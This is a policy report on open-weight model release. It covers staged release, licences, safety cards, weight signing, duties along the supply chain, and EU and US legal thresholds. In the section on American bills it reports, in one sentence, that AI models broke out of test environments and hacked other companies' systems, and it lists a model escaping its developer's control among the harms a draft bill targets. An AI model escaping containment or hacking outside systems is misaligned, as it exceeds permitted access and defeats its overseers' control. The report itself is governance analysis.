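Verified downloads are modeled on medical repositories such as the UK Biobank, which give sensitive data only to approved researchers who meet security standards. These repositories are good evidence that an institution can vet applicants routinely. But Özcan and colleagues would let researchers download models that exceed the safety threshold. LLaMA's history suggests this is a problem, because a leak of these models would do the most harm. It would be safer to give vetted researchers white-box access to these models in a sandbox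 and keep gated downloads for models below the threshold.

A sandbox for a very large model would cost more because it needs expensive chips as well as staff. Özcan and colleagues think developers who believe in openness should be ready to pay for it. Some developers would probably offer no research access unless a standard made it a condition of offering the model commercially.

### Running a staged release

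OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019. It published four sizes of the model over nine months, from smallest to largest, while it and outside partners studied the risks. Stability AI tried something similar with Stable Diffusion in 2022, starting with a hosted version, but the weights leaked 12 days later. A staged release therefore needs tight security around the weights from the first day.

Inkling 2 Small is a recent example on a much shorter schedule. Thinking Machines Lab tested early checkpoints under the name Fledge-Alpha on a coding platform. On 5 November 2026 it opened the model to hosted use and fine-tuning, and planned to publish the weights the following week, once outsiders had finished their safety tests. A week is long enough to complete tests already under way, but it leaves little time to learn how people misuse a model. Solaiman estimates that substantial research on social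 effects takes weeks or months, and sometimes years.

Thinking Machines proposes choosing, at each step, the most open option that the evidence supports, while moving fast enough for defenders' lessons to stay relevant. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months in cyber capability, which roughly limits how long the stages should take. If the stages for a leading model take longer, someone else may have published an equivalent model before they end. The plan below takes 14 weeks, but the stage lengths are suggestions because the field has no standard ones.

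| Stage | Entry condition | Length | Evidence that permits the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted defenders and researchers, on the developer's computers | The developer has finished its worst-case tests and written down what would stop the release | 6 weeks | Outside testers find no unacceptable danger in versions without safeguards; defenders have had time to fix the worst flaws they found |
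| Public hosted use | Monitoring works, and the weights are secure | 4 weeks | Serious misuse is rare even among the requests that filters blocked |
| Public hosted fine-tuning, without downloads | The provider can inspect training examples | 4 weeks | Customers' versions stay within the range that the worst-case tests covered |
| Open weights | The model passes the release rule, and an outside reviewer has seen the evidence | Permanent | Not applicable, though later findings should inform the next model |

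The first stage is the longest because outside testers need the time. *Expanding External Access* estimates that experimental white-box work would take more than 20 business days. A small model far from any danger threshold could skip most of this process, and a model that is clearly too dangerous should stop at the first stage.

Evidence from the hosted stages can mislead a developer deciding whether to publish the weights. Suppose a provider blocks 400 serious attempts to get help with cyberattacks and finds that none succeeded. The filters worked, but publishing the weights would remove them. Seger and colleagues similarly argue that if a developer has to add many safety measures between stages, open release will probably lead to misuse. A month without such attempts is less informative, because a careful criminal may avoid a monitored service and wait for the download.

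Staging also has drawbacks. Competitors can win customers during the delay unless the same rules bind them, and people who would benefit from the model have to wait. A company that earns money from the hosted version may like making them wait, so the delay can easily become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

A standard could prevent this by requiring developers to set a review date whenever they delay a stage, perhaps no more than six months ahead. Thinking Machines accepts that a model held back today may become less risky as defences improve, and the review should test whether it has. The developer would rerun the important tests, report which weaknesses defenders had fixed, and either widen access or publish a new review date and a list of the evidence still missing. If the developer misses the deadline, the weights shouldn't be released automatically, since nobody could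 reverse that. After a second postponement, an outside reviewer should decide whether the reasons for the delay still hold.

### Sharing the rest while the largest weights stay private

A developer can publish other parts of its work while it delays releasing its largest model, or even if that model never becomes safe to release. Documentation, evaluation results and training data allow some scrutiny straight away, though the developer should first remove dangerous material from the data. Code helps other laboratories more than individuals, for the reasons given in the component table, so a developer worried about a well-funded rival or a hostile state should decide separately whether to publish it.

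Releasing smaller models for download preserves more of the ordinary practices of open source. People can run them privately, adapt them to a language, or use them to develop methods for studying model internals. They are less useful for studying abilities that appear only in the largest models, because, as Seger and colleagues note, smaller models don't reliably show these abilities even after fine-tuning on a larger model's output. A sensible approach would be to release the weights of a smaller model trained on similar data and give vetted researchers access to the large one. Researchers could then develop a method on the smaller model and check it on the large one.

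A model's smaller size is a poor guide to its safety, however. Inkling 2 Small has 594 billion parameters, which would take up about 1.2 terabytes at 16-bit precision, and it scores far higher on a general index of ability than the company's earlier and supposedly larger Inkling. A developer that withholds its biggest model should run the same worst-case tests on the smaller one and apply the same release rule, especially if it trained the smaller model on the bigger one's answers.

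## Writing the licence and the documents that travel with the model

A developer that lets people download a model has to tell them in the licence what they may do with it. In the documents it publishes with the weights, it should also tell them how it made the model, how the model behaves and whom to contact about a fault.

### What a licence can do

Copyright lets the owner of a work stop others from copying it. A licence gives permission to copy on conditions, and the owner can sue someone who breaks them even if that person never signed anything. A contract binds only the people who agreed to it.

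Software licences rely on copyright. Courts accept that copyright can protect source code, but it is much more doubtful that it protects model weights. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that US copyright law probably doesn't protect weights, since a court could see them as purely functional. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, add that copyright requires a human author, though they note that no precedent has settled the question.

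If weights have no copyright, a licence that restricts their use has to work as a contract, which is difficult once the model reaches people who haven't agreed to it. Suppose a developer makes people accept its terms before they download a model. If one of them reposts the file and a stranger downloads it without seeing the terms, the developer may have a claim against the person who posted it but probably has none against the stranger. A rival can also collect the model's output from the web and train on it without agreeing to anything. Some US courts won't enforce a contract that forbids copying something copyright law doesn't protect, even against a person who did agree.

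These doubts matter far more for restrictive licences than for permissive ones. If nobody owns the weights, someone who relied on a permissive licence has lost very little, because the developer had no copyright to enforce. But a developer's licence terms banning harmful uses may then have no legal force.

A licence also can't give away other people's rights. If a developer trained a model on a novel without permission, the novelist may still have a claim, whatever the developer's licence allows.

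### Permissive and restrictive licences

The table compares three permissive licences with two that restrict use. Responsible AI Licenses, or RAILs, let people share and modify a model but ban a list of harmful uses.

| Licence | Use | Modification | Redistribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | Unrestricted | Unrestricted | Yes, with the notices attached |
| Apache 2.0 | Unrestricted, but people who sue over patents in the model lose their patent licence | Unrestricted | Yes, with the licence and notices attached and changed files marked |
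| OpenMDW-1.1 | Unrestricted, but people who sue over patents or copyright in the model lose all their rights under the licence | Unrestricted | Yes, with the licence and notices attached |
| RAIL (Stable Diffusion's version) | Restricted, with bans covering deception, discrimination and some medical and legal uses, among others | Yes, within the same limits | Yes, if the new recipients accept the same limits |
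| Meta's Llama licence | Restricted by a use policy, the size of the company and, for some models, its location | Yes, within the same limits | Yes, on Meta's terms |

Permissive licences are the most common. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found Apache 2.0 on 223 of them and MIT on 63. Another 75 had no explicit licence, which leaves users unsure whether they have permission.

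The Linux Foundation wrote OpenMDW (Open Model, Data and Weights) because a model release contains several kinds of material. LF AI & Data recommends a different type of licence for each. *For Approval* (Dolan, 2026), the Linux Foundation's request for the Open Source Initiative to approve OpenMDW, reports that academics found it hard to work out which licence belonged with which files. OpenMDW covers the whole release with one short text. It grants copyright, patent, database and trade secret rights together, so users don't need to know which of these rights apply to weights. It also places no restrictions on a model's output.

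NVIDIA had put 19 models under OpenMDW-1.1 by August 2026. In *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape*, published on the licence's own website, Cross (2026) counted 48 groups of releases from 12 groups of publishers under either version of OpenMDW. That is a respectable start, but far more releases use Apache 2.0. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, says in TechTarget's *A legal minefield* that he sees no compelling reason to choose OpenMDW over an established open-source licence.

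The main dispute during the Open Source Initiative's review was over the clause on lawsuits. Under Apache 2.0, people lose their patent licence if they bring a patent claim over the licensed work. OpenMDW-1.1 extends this to copyright claims and ends all of a person's rights under the licence. A programmer who suspected that a developer had trained a model on her code would have to give up her licence to the model to sue. Fleming (2026), in *For Approval*, pointed out that anyone with a copy of ordinary licensed material can inspect it to judge whether an infringement claim is valid, but can't do this with a model. Suing may be the only way for the programmer to find out whether her suspicion is right.

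Dolan replied that the Open Source Definition doesn't mention what may end a licence, and that the Initiative had once approved a licence that ended after any intellectual property claim. Fontana (2026), in *For Approval*, answered that past approvals don't bind the Initiative, which can also reject a licence for failing to provide "software freedom". His concern seems justified, since the clause puts pressure on the people most likely to have a genuine complaint about training data. Removing the clause would leave most of what makes OpenMDW useful.

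### Should a licence restrict use?

An open-source licence can't forbid any field of use, so a licence that bans military applications, as DeepSeek's older one does, isn't open source, even if the restriction is sensible. MIT and Apache 2.0 let people use a model for any purpose, subject only to general law.

Supporters of restrictions reply that models can do more harm than most software, and that a developer should at least tell people which uses it considers unacceptable. Chae and colleagues think such rules can shape what a community expects of its members even when nobody can enforce them in court. A hosting platform can also cite a written ban when it removes a model, as can a company's lawyers when they stop a project.

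Some developers try to restrict how people use an openly licensed model by publishing a separate acceptable-use policy. Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models but releases most of them under Apache 2.0, and the model cards don't mention the policy. Chae and colleagues argue that this doesn't work, because Apache 2.0 already grants broad rights to use the model and lists all the conditions for passing it on, so a separate policy can't add more. The Apertus team's gate is better because people have to accept the policy before getting the model, though someone who gets a copy elsewhere may have seen only the Apache licence.

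There is little evidence that developers enforce their restrictions. Henderson and Lemley found in December 2024 that developers had suspended some accounts, but none had gone to court for damages or an order to stop. Stable Diffusion should have been an easy test case, since its licence forbids harassment and many people had used it to make sexual images of others without their consent. The San Francisco City Attorney sued the owners of websites that used modified open models to make such images, but he sued under state law and didn't rely on a developer's licence.

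Enforcing a licence is difficult even for a willing developer, which has to discover what someone did on a private computer, find out who did it and persuade a court that the terms apply. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* adds that usually only the owner of the rights, or someone acting for the owner, can enforce a licence. The victim of a fake image can't enforce Stable Diffusion's licence on her own, even when someone has clearly broken it.

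California's AI Transparency Act nevertheless requires certain developers to include a licence term obliging other companies to preserve a system's ability to label its output as AI-generated. If the developer learns that a company has removed this ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. Revoking the licence doesn't delete the company's copy. It would also be awkward for a developer using Apache 2.0, because that licence grants copyright permission irrevocably.

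Lawful users spend time and money complying with restrictive terms. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), an audit of AI licences, treats use-restricted licences as a separate category because complying with them is fundamentally different from complying with rules on distribution. A company can comply with distribution rules by checking once, before it ships a product, that the right notices are attached, but to comply with a rule on use, it has to keep track of what its customers do with the product.

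Fontana says that company-written licences are unfamiliar, hard to interpret and often elaborately restrictive, which creates legal risk that a real open-source licence doesn't. A hospital that wanted to build on a model with limits on medical use would need a lawyer to tell it whether its project was allowed. The burden is probably greatest for small organisations, which are less likely to have a lawyer. Nobody seems to have measured how many projects are abandoned for this reason. Partnership on AI also warns that restrictions may push people towards less restricted models, reducing use of and investment in the safest ones.

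Use restrictions are a poor substitute for deciding whether to release a model with dangerous capabilities. Liability for breach of contract will not deter someone planning a biological attack. Restrictions make more sense for ordinary businesses, which have a reputation and assets to lose. A standard could allow them on three conditions: the developer puts them in the licence itself, makes people accept them before downloading, and doesn't call the release open source. It should also encourage developers to share one short list of banned uses, so that lawyers don't have to learn a new list for each model. Henderson and Lemley would go further and leave it to legislation to distinguish good uses from bad ones.

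### What should accompany the weights

Documents raise fewer legal problems than restrictions, and they help the people most likely to act on them. A release should come with:

- *Test results and known limits*, including the strongest attack the developer tried, what it didn't test and how the model fails.
- *Data information*, covering where the training data came from and what the developer filtered out.
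- *Lineage*, meaning the earlier models this one builds on and any whose output the developer trained it on.
- *Advice for adapters*, such as which safeguards fine-tuning weakens and which tests to repeat afterwards.
- *A contact for safety reports*, with a stated process for dealing with them.
- *A cryptographic signature*, which lets people check where a file came from.

Of the 500 models that Chae and colleagues examined, 498 had a model card, but only 376 had safety-specific information and 106 had an acceptable-use policy. Popular models were no better documented than less popular ones, so demand from users doesn't seem to be improving the cards. Documentation varied mostly by developer, with Meta and Google covering safety topics more often than Alibaba did for Qwen.

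Some of these figures may overstate the quality of the cards. Chae and colleagues counted safety topics by searching for keywords, and "capabilities" was a keyword for both information security and weapons of mass destruction. A card that advertised a model's coding capabilities would therefore count towards both topics. They report that 288 cards covered information security and 256 covered weapons of mass destruction, but probably far fewer contained useful safety information on either.

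The paper finds two main faults in the cards. Many contain only vague warnings, such as that the model "may generate harmful content", without explaining what the developer tested or when the safeguards fail. They also rarely disclose whether the developer used another model to write training examples or judge answers. Someone who adapts the model then can't tell where its refusal behaviour came from, or whether it has inherited another model's faults.

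Chae and colleagues propose a remedy in three layers: a *safety card* that gives information, a standard acceptable-use policy that sets out what people should not do, and a licence, written for models, that gives the policy legal backing.

#### The safety card

The card lists a model's origins before its benchmark scores. The developer names every base model, and every model that supplied training examples, answers to imitate or feedback. The developer then records how the model responded when testers made harmful requests directly, reworded them, framed them as fiction or built up to them over several turns. For example, the developer might report that the model refused 95% of direct requests. The card also has spaces for the least effort needed to bypass the safeguards, any tests the developer didn't run and a safety contact.

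A notice for adapters explains that the model card's findings apply only to this release. Anyone who publishes a fine-tuned version must update or replace the card, and should repeat at least the most important tests. This would prevent adapters from copying the original card and implying that its safety results still hold, which is a common kind of misleading documentation.

However, the template has detailed questions about refusals but no required entry for what the model can do after someone removes them, which is the most important result for open weights. A standard should add a summary of the worst-case tests. Honest answers about lineage may also be hard to get. A company that copied a rival's model through fraudulent accounts has a strong incentive to tick "unknown", and outsiders would struggle to prove otherwise.

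A card this long could become a form that people fill in without thinking. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that compulsory disclosures such as privacy notices often fail to inform anyone, but they expect developers to read more carefully than consumers. That is plausible for a company choosing a model for its product, but less so for a hobbyist. A one-page summary at the top would help both readers.

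#### The policy and the licence

Chae and colleagues adopt Meta's policy for Llama 4 instead of drafting their own. They attach it to a revised Apache 2.0 licence that lets the developer end the licence of anyone who seriously breaks it. The revision replaces references to copyright with broader wording about intellectual property and "other rights", covers the model's output and makes clear that the licence grants no rights in the training data. Anyone who changes the model must say so in the model card.

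The broader wording avoids assuming that copyright applies, but it can't create a right the developer doesn't have. If weights turn out to have no legal protection, the revised licence will again depend on whether each user agreed to it. The licence would also no longer qualify as open source. One clause requires anyone who uses the model to train another, and distributes the new model, to begin its name with the original's. This is impractical because a developer who merged two models with this clause would have to put both names first.

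The safety card is the most useful of the three proposals and doesn't depend on the others. A standard could require one for every release of a capable model, including those under MIT or Apache 2.0.

#### Signing the files

To sign a weight file, the developer first runs it through a hash function, which produces a short string of characters called a hash. Changing even one bit of the file would produce a different hash. The developer then signs the hash with a private key that nobody else has, and publishes the matching public key. Anyone who downloads the file can calculate its hash again and use the public key to check that it matches the one the developer signed.

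A valid signature proves that the file came from the holder of the key and hasn't been altered since, but not that the model is safe. It mainly protects people from tampered files uploaded under a trusted name. The signature should also cover the safety card, so nobody can swap in a more flattering one.

Fine-tuning or compressing a model changes its hash, so the original signature no longer matches. Whoever modifies the model therefore needs to sign the new file and record the hash of the file they started from. If everyone does this, people can trace a model back to its source, but dishonest people can leave the record out. Partnership on AI suggests that developers could also hide a "fingerprint" in the weights, which might identify a copy without the help of whoever modified it, but warns that determined people may be able to remove it. A standard could already require signatures, but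 it is too early to require fingerprints that survive modification.

### Dividing the duties

Partnership on AI first published its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* in 2023, mainly for developers. It later extended the guidance to other people who handle a model, drawing on an April 2024 workshop with the code-sharing site GitHub. The version for open models lists 15 measures and who should lead on each. Several measures have more than one leader, so the numbers in the table add up to more than 15.

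| Who | Measures they lead | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | 12 | Filter the data, test the model, build in safeguards, write guidance, sign the files, stage the release |
| Adapter | 1 | Add safety measures suited to the new purpose |
| Hosting platform | 5 | Moderate models, accept reports, act on violations, decide when to stop hosting a model |
| Application builder | 6 | Add filters for the product, label AI-generated content, monitor use, respond to complaints |

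The developer's long list is reasonable, because only the developer can act before the weights are released. The adapter's short list is harder to defend, because adapters can remove a safeguard or add a dangerous skill, and others may not know what they changed. Adapters do have a supporting role in seven other measures, including testing, and Partnership on AI accepts that they may deserve closer attention as this part of the industry matures. A standard should make adapters responsible for describing their changes and repeating the affected tests.

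Hosting platforms have more practical power than their five measures suggest. A platform such as Hugging Face can remove a file, hide it from search results or suspend the account that uploaded it. Users accept the platform's terms when they register, and those terms let it do this whether or not anyone owns copyright in the weights. Partnership on AI recommends a structured form for reporting abuse and a consistent way of interpreting licences when someone asks for a model's removal. Platforms could also publish a list of licences whose terms are clear enough for them to act on.

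Platforms that run models for their users can also monitor requests. On platforms that only offer downloads, suspending accounts affects uploaders more than downloaders.

Partnership on AI also considers having platforms review a model's documents before publishing the model. This would catch missing safety cards, but it would slow down developers who upload new versions frequently and could make the platform legally more like a publisher. As a sensible compromise, platforms could automatically check that the card, licence, lineage and signature are present, and use human review only for models whose developers report a dangerous capability or whose users report a problem.

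### One flaw, several copies

An invented case shows how these duties fit together. A company publishes an open-weight model in January. A university fine-tunes it for clinics in Senegal, where people write decimals with a comma. A hobbyist compresses the university's version to run on a laptop, and a small firm builds a note-taking app on the compressed copy. In June, a nurse notices that the app has turned a dose of "0,5 mg" into "5 mg". The fault comes from the original model, which sometimes drops a zero before a comma.

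The nurse knows only the firm, so her report has to travel up the chain before a correction can travel down it.

| Who | What they can do | What they can't do |
|---|---|---|
| The firm | Switch off the feature or add a dose check that day | Update a laptop that never goes online |
| The hobbyist | Post a warning, then compress a corrected version | Correct the fault alone without further training |
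| The university | Warn users, fine-tune the corrected model and test it again | Replace the hobbyist's file |
| The company | Find the cause, publish corrected weights and warn everyone it can | Change or recall any existing copy |
| The hosting platform | Put a warning on every listed version and notify the accounts that uploaded them | See copies on other sites or private computers |

The firm can act fastest, even though it understands the model least. It can add a check that compares each dose with the original note, which protects patients while the others repair the model. The repair takes longer because the company's corrected weights don't include the university's fine-tuning. The university has to repeat the fine-tuning on them, and the hobbyist then has to compress the result, before the firm can install it.

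Any of them may fail to act. The student who did the fine-tuning may have left the university, and the hobbyist may have lost interest. If the university, the hobbyist and the firm each have an independent 80% chance of doing their part, the chance that the repair reaches the app is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%.

A lineage record improves those odds because a warning no longer has to pass through the people in between. If the hobbyist's file names the original model, the firm can subscribe to the company's safety notices and learn of the fault directly. The firm would still have to wait for a corrected version or make one itself, but it could add the dose check at once. The platform could use the same record to find every listed descendant of the faulty model, including those whose makers haven't heard of the nurse's report.

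A notice about the fault will not reach every copy. Someone else who adapted the model may have renamed it and removed the lineage record. Someone may have shared the file over BitTorrent, which has no accounts to notify. A second clinic may have copied the app onto a laptop with no internet connection, so its staff will learn about the fault only if somebody tells them or they notice a wrong dose.

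## Setting legal scope without closing off open development

A developer that ignores a voluntary standard risks little except its reputation. Governments can make ignoring a standard riskier without writing the technical rules, but they have to decide which models and developers the law covers. If they choose badly, a university could need a lawyer to publish a harmless model while a start-up publishes a dangerous one freely.

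### How a voluntary standard gains force

The mildest method is for a law to recognise the standard as one way of complying. The EU AI Act sets broad duties for developers of general-purpose models, who can show that they meet them by following a voluntary Code of Practice, finished in July 2025. Developers who don't sign the Code have to show compliance by other means. Özcan and colleagues note that, because open weights are so hard to monitor after release, the Code concentrates on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users. Experts can update a code like this faster than a legislature can amend a law, but the people who write it gain some of the legislature's power, which is a good reason to include open-source developers in the drafting.

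A safe harbour from liability protects developers from some lawsuits if they follow the standard. Without one, a court decides after the harm whether the developer took reasonable care. Complete immunity would go too far, because the standard might miss a danger and the victim would have nobody to sue. It would be better for the court to presume that a compliant developer was careful, but let the victim prove otherwise, for example by showing that the developer hid a bad test result. Developers will value this protection more if lawsuits become easier to bring. A House Democrat proposed a draft law in October 2026 that would make suing easier, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

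Governments can also refuse to buy models that don't meet the standard. This puts little pressure on a developer that gives its weights away, but it does affect companies that host the model or build products on it for public agencies. OpenAI has proposed such a rule for the US government. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the rule, like the audits proposed alongside it, relies on evaluation methods that don't exist yet. Officials could start with things they can already check, such as a signed model file, a completed safety card and a report on worst-case tests.

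Export rules are much blunter. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, even one living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all customers (Khawam, 2026). Nobody can switch off a model that people have already downloaded. Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of these models, but only at the right chokepoints. In practice, the controls have to apply before the weights are published or to something other than the weights, such as chips.

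### Compute, capability or size

Lawmakers mostly use three measures to decide who has to follow the rules, and each makes characteristic mistakes.

| Measure | Whom it catches by mistake | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Developers of large but weak models | Developers of efficient models, and people who strip out safeguards with a little fine-tuning |
| Measured capability | Small developers who must pay for tests to prove that they are exempt | Developers whose tests failed to bring out what the model can do |
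| Developer size | Large companies that publish modest models | Small or state-backed laboratories with very capable models |

Compute is the easiest criterion to apply, because a developer can estimate it before training begins and a regulator can check the estimate against the number of chips. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would make government testing compulsory for any developer whose systems cross a compute threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

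Training compute is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. Swiss universities pretrained the larger Apertus model, which has 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens. That took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, estimated at six operations per parameter per token. DeepSeek-V3 is more capable but took about half as many, 3.3 × 10²⁴. A legal threshold of 5 × 10²⁴ operations would therefore cover the Apertus model and exempt DeepSeek-V3.

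Capability is closer to what lawmakers care about. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, recommends regulating capability, risk and enforceable controls rather than openness alone. But a developer would have to test its model to learn whether the law requires testing. A definition based on harm is even harder to apply. The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026) describes a draft bill from Anthropic that would let the government block a model that risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. No benchmark estimates how many people a model might kill, so careful experts could easily disagree about whether a model meets the definition.

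A legal threshold based on company size is easy to check in a company's accounts and exempts nearly every university. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares with state laws. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, the draft's main duties would fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. They would have to publish a safety framework, report accidents and accept outside audits. A well-funded laboratory with revenue below that threshold could train an equally capable model without taking on any of these duties.

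Compute, test results and developer size work better together, and California's 2025 frontier AI law already combines two of these measures. It covers developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts its heaviest duties on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. A sharing standard could use compute to decide who runs a cheap screening test, and the results to decide who needs full worst-case testing. The developer's size would affect only the paperwork and who pays. A university that crossed the compute threshold could run a shared test suite with help from a public institute. A start-up with a dangerous model would face the full release rule even if it had no revenue.

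### Open models under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the European market, including developers based elsewhere. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video.

Developers of free and open-source models get a partial waiver. To qualify, they must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and share the model. They don't have to publish training data or code, so qualifying for the waiver is much easier than meeting the Open Source AI Definition.

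The guidelines rule out licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, and licences that add restrictions once a product has a certain number of users. Llama 2's licence would therefore not qualify. Developers may restrict specific uses that seriously threaten safety or people's rights, provided the limits are proportionate and don't discriminate.

Developers also lose the waiver if they charge for the model or otherwise make money from it. This can include collecting personal data for purposes other than security, compatibility or interoperability, which matters for gated downloads. The Apertus team asks for email addresses to tell people about updates. That is probably close enough to the permitted purposes, but a developer that used the same list for marketing would risk losing the waiver.

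| Duty | Closed model | Open model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | Waived | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes | Waived | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | Waived | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
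| Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | No | No | Yes |

Developers of open models still have the last two duties because publishing weights doesn't reveal what a model was trained on or whether its developer respected copyright. The waived duties are partly redundant when anyone can inspect the model.

That reasoning fails for *systemic risk*, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. Publishing a model's weights doesn't make it less capable of helping with an attack, and the Act's preamble notes that compliance measures may be harder to apply after an open release. Developers of these models therefore have to evaluate them and reduce their risks whether or not the weights are published. The Commission can order a company to withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, but the order wouldn't affect copies of open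 weights that people have already downloaded.

The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must notify the Commission, but can argue that the model is less capable than expected for that much computation. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

Someone who modifies a model can become the provider of a new one. Under the guidelines, this normally happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, they use a third of the relevant threshold instead. That threshold is 10²⁵ floating-point operations for a model with systemic risk and 10²³ for any other. For a model without systemic risk, the new provider's duties cover only the modification.

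The Commission proposed changes to the Act in November 2025, in its digital omnibus package. The proposal would mainly postpone rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, and would not change the open-source waiver. The Commission can adjust the 10²⁵ threshold without a new law, so a sharing standard should refer to the EU's current threshold instead of stating a fixed number.

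### The EU thresholds applied to one model and its fine-tune

Suppose a developer publishes a new language model that took as much computing to train as DeepSeek-V3, and someone else then fine-tunes it on 10 million tokens. If the model has 37 billion active parameters, the fine-tuning takes 6 × 37 billion × 10 million, or about 2.2 × 10¹⁸, operations.

| What the regulator checks | Operations used | Threshold | Result |
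|---|---|---|---|
| Is the original a general-purpose model? | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 10²³ | Yes, 33 times over |
| Does the law presume systemic risk? | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | No, about a third of the threshold |
| Does the fine-tuner become a provider? | 2.2 × 10¹⁸ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | No, about 500,000 times below |

With a qualifying licence, the original developer would have to provide only the copyright policy and the data summary, unless the Commission designated the model as a systemic risk. The fine-tuner would have no obligations as a provider of a general-purpose model, even under the fallback threshold of 3.3 × 10²² operations, because the fine-tune uses about 15,000 times fewer operations than that.

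This result is sensible when a university is teaching the model Swahili, but not when someone has removed the model's refusals, which can take far less than 10 million tokens. A person would have to train this model on about 4.9 trillion tokens to become a provider under the one-third rule, and hardly anyone needs that much training to make a model more dangerous. An adapter's duty under a sharing standard to describe and test changes therefore shouldn't depend on how much computing the changes took. Other laws still apply to people who commit crimes with a modified model.

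The 10²⁵ threshold can be hard to apply to models close to it, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. By the same rule of thumb, the model's pre-training took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, 3% under the threshold. The Commission's guidelines also count post-training, and further training equivalent to about a trillion tokens would take the model over. The rule of thumb also tends to underestimate the total. The model may well have crossed the threshold, but outsiders can't confirm that without DeepSeek's records, so they can't tell whether the waiver applies.

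### The American bills

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law on the release of frontier models, and the most advanced bipartisan effort in the Senate had already run into trouble. In September, Majority Leader John Thune was negotiating a bill with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters account of the terms. Developers of the most capable models would have a duty of care to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The federal law would override state AI laws.

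The senators had not published any text and were still arguing over who should run the tests. Two weeks later, the talks had stalled. In *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, Everett and Gold (2026) reported doubts that the senators could even introduce a bill before the November election.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three other bills that members of Congress have since proposed. One revises the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a July bill to create federal oversight of both the development and deployment of frontier AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

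| Bill | Main sponsors | Who tests the models | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy, Don Beyer | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding safety standards, limits on how fast capabilities grow, and liability for what models do to third parties |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | A developer needs approval before it releases an advanced model |
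| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Lori Trahan | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties. Its sponsors published an outline on 19 November, and Targeted News Service dates the discussion draft to 2 December. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs justifies the bill by pointing to models that broke out of test environments and hacked other companies' systems. Maloy wants clear rules and outside checks on AI companies' work before their models go into wide use.

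The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the bill became law, but most of the bill's other measures would start 18 months later. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem. The current Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again in the next one.

One objection to the SAFE AI Act is that it would end open-weight release, which a law can do without an explicit ban. Under the draft, developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A company that has published its weights can't monitor users to reduce that risk, and could face claims years later over a copy that a stranger modified. Emergency orders create a similar problem, because a regulator that can't halt a model after it has been downloaded has good reason to block its release.

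The objection is convincing if liability extends to modified copies. It is a much weaker argument against testing, because developers of open weights can have their models tested before release like anyone else. The draft also concerns frontier models, so it shouldn't affect most people who publish weights. Lawmakers could remove much of the threat by exempting the original developer from liability when someone else's modification caused the harm, unless a proper worst-case test would have revealed the danger. That would give developers a strong reason to run the tests and keep the reports.

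People who want stricter rules have criticized Anthropic's draft, which sets thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic has said it will revise the draft.

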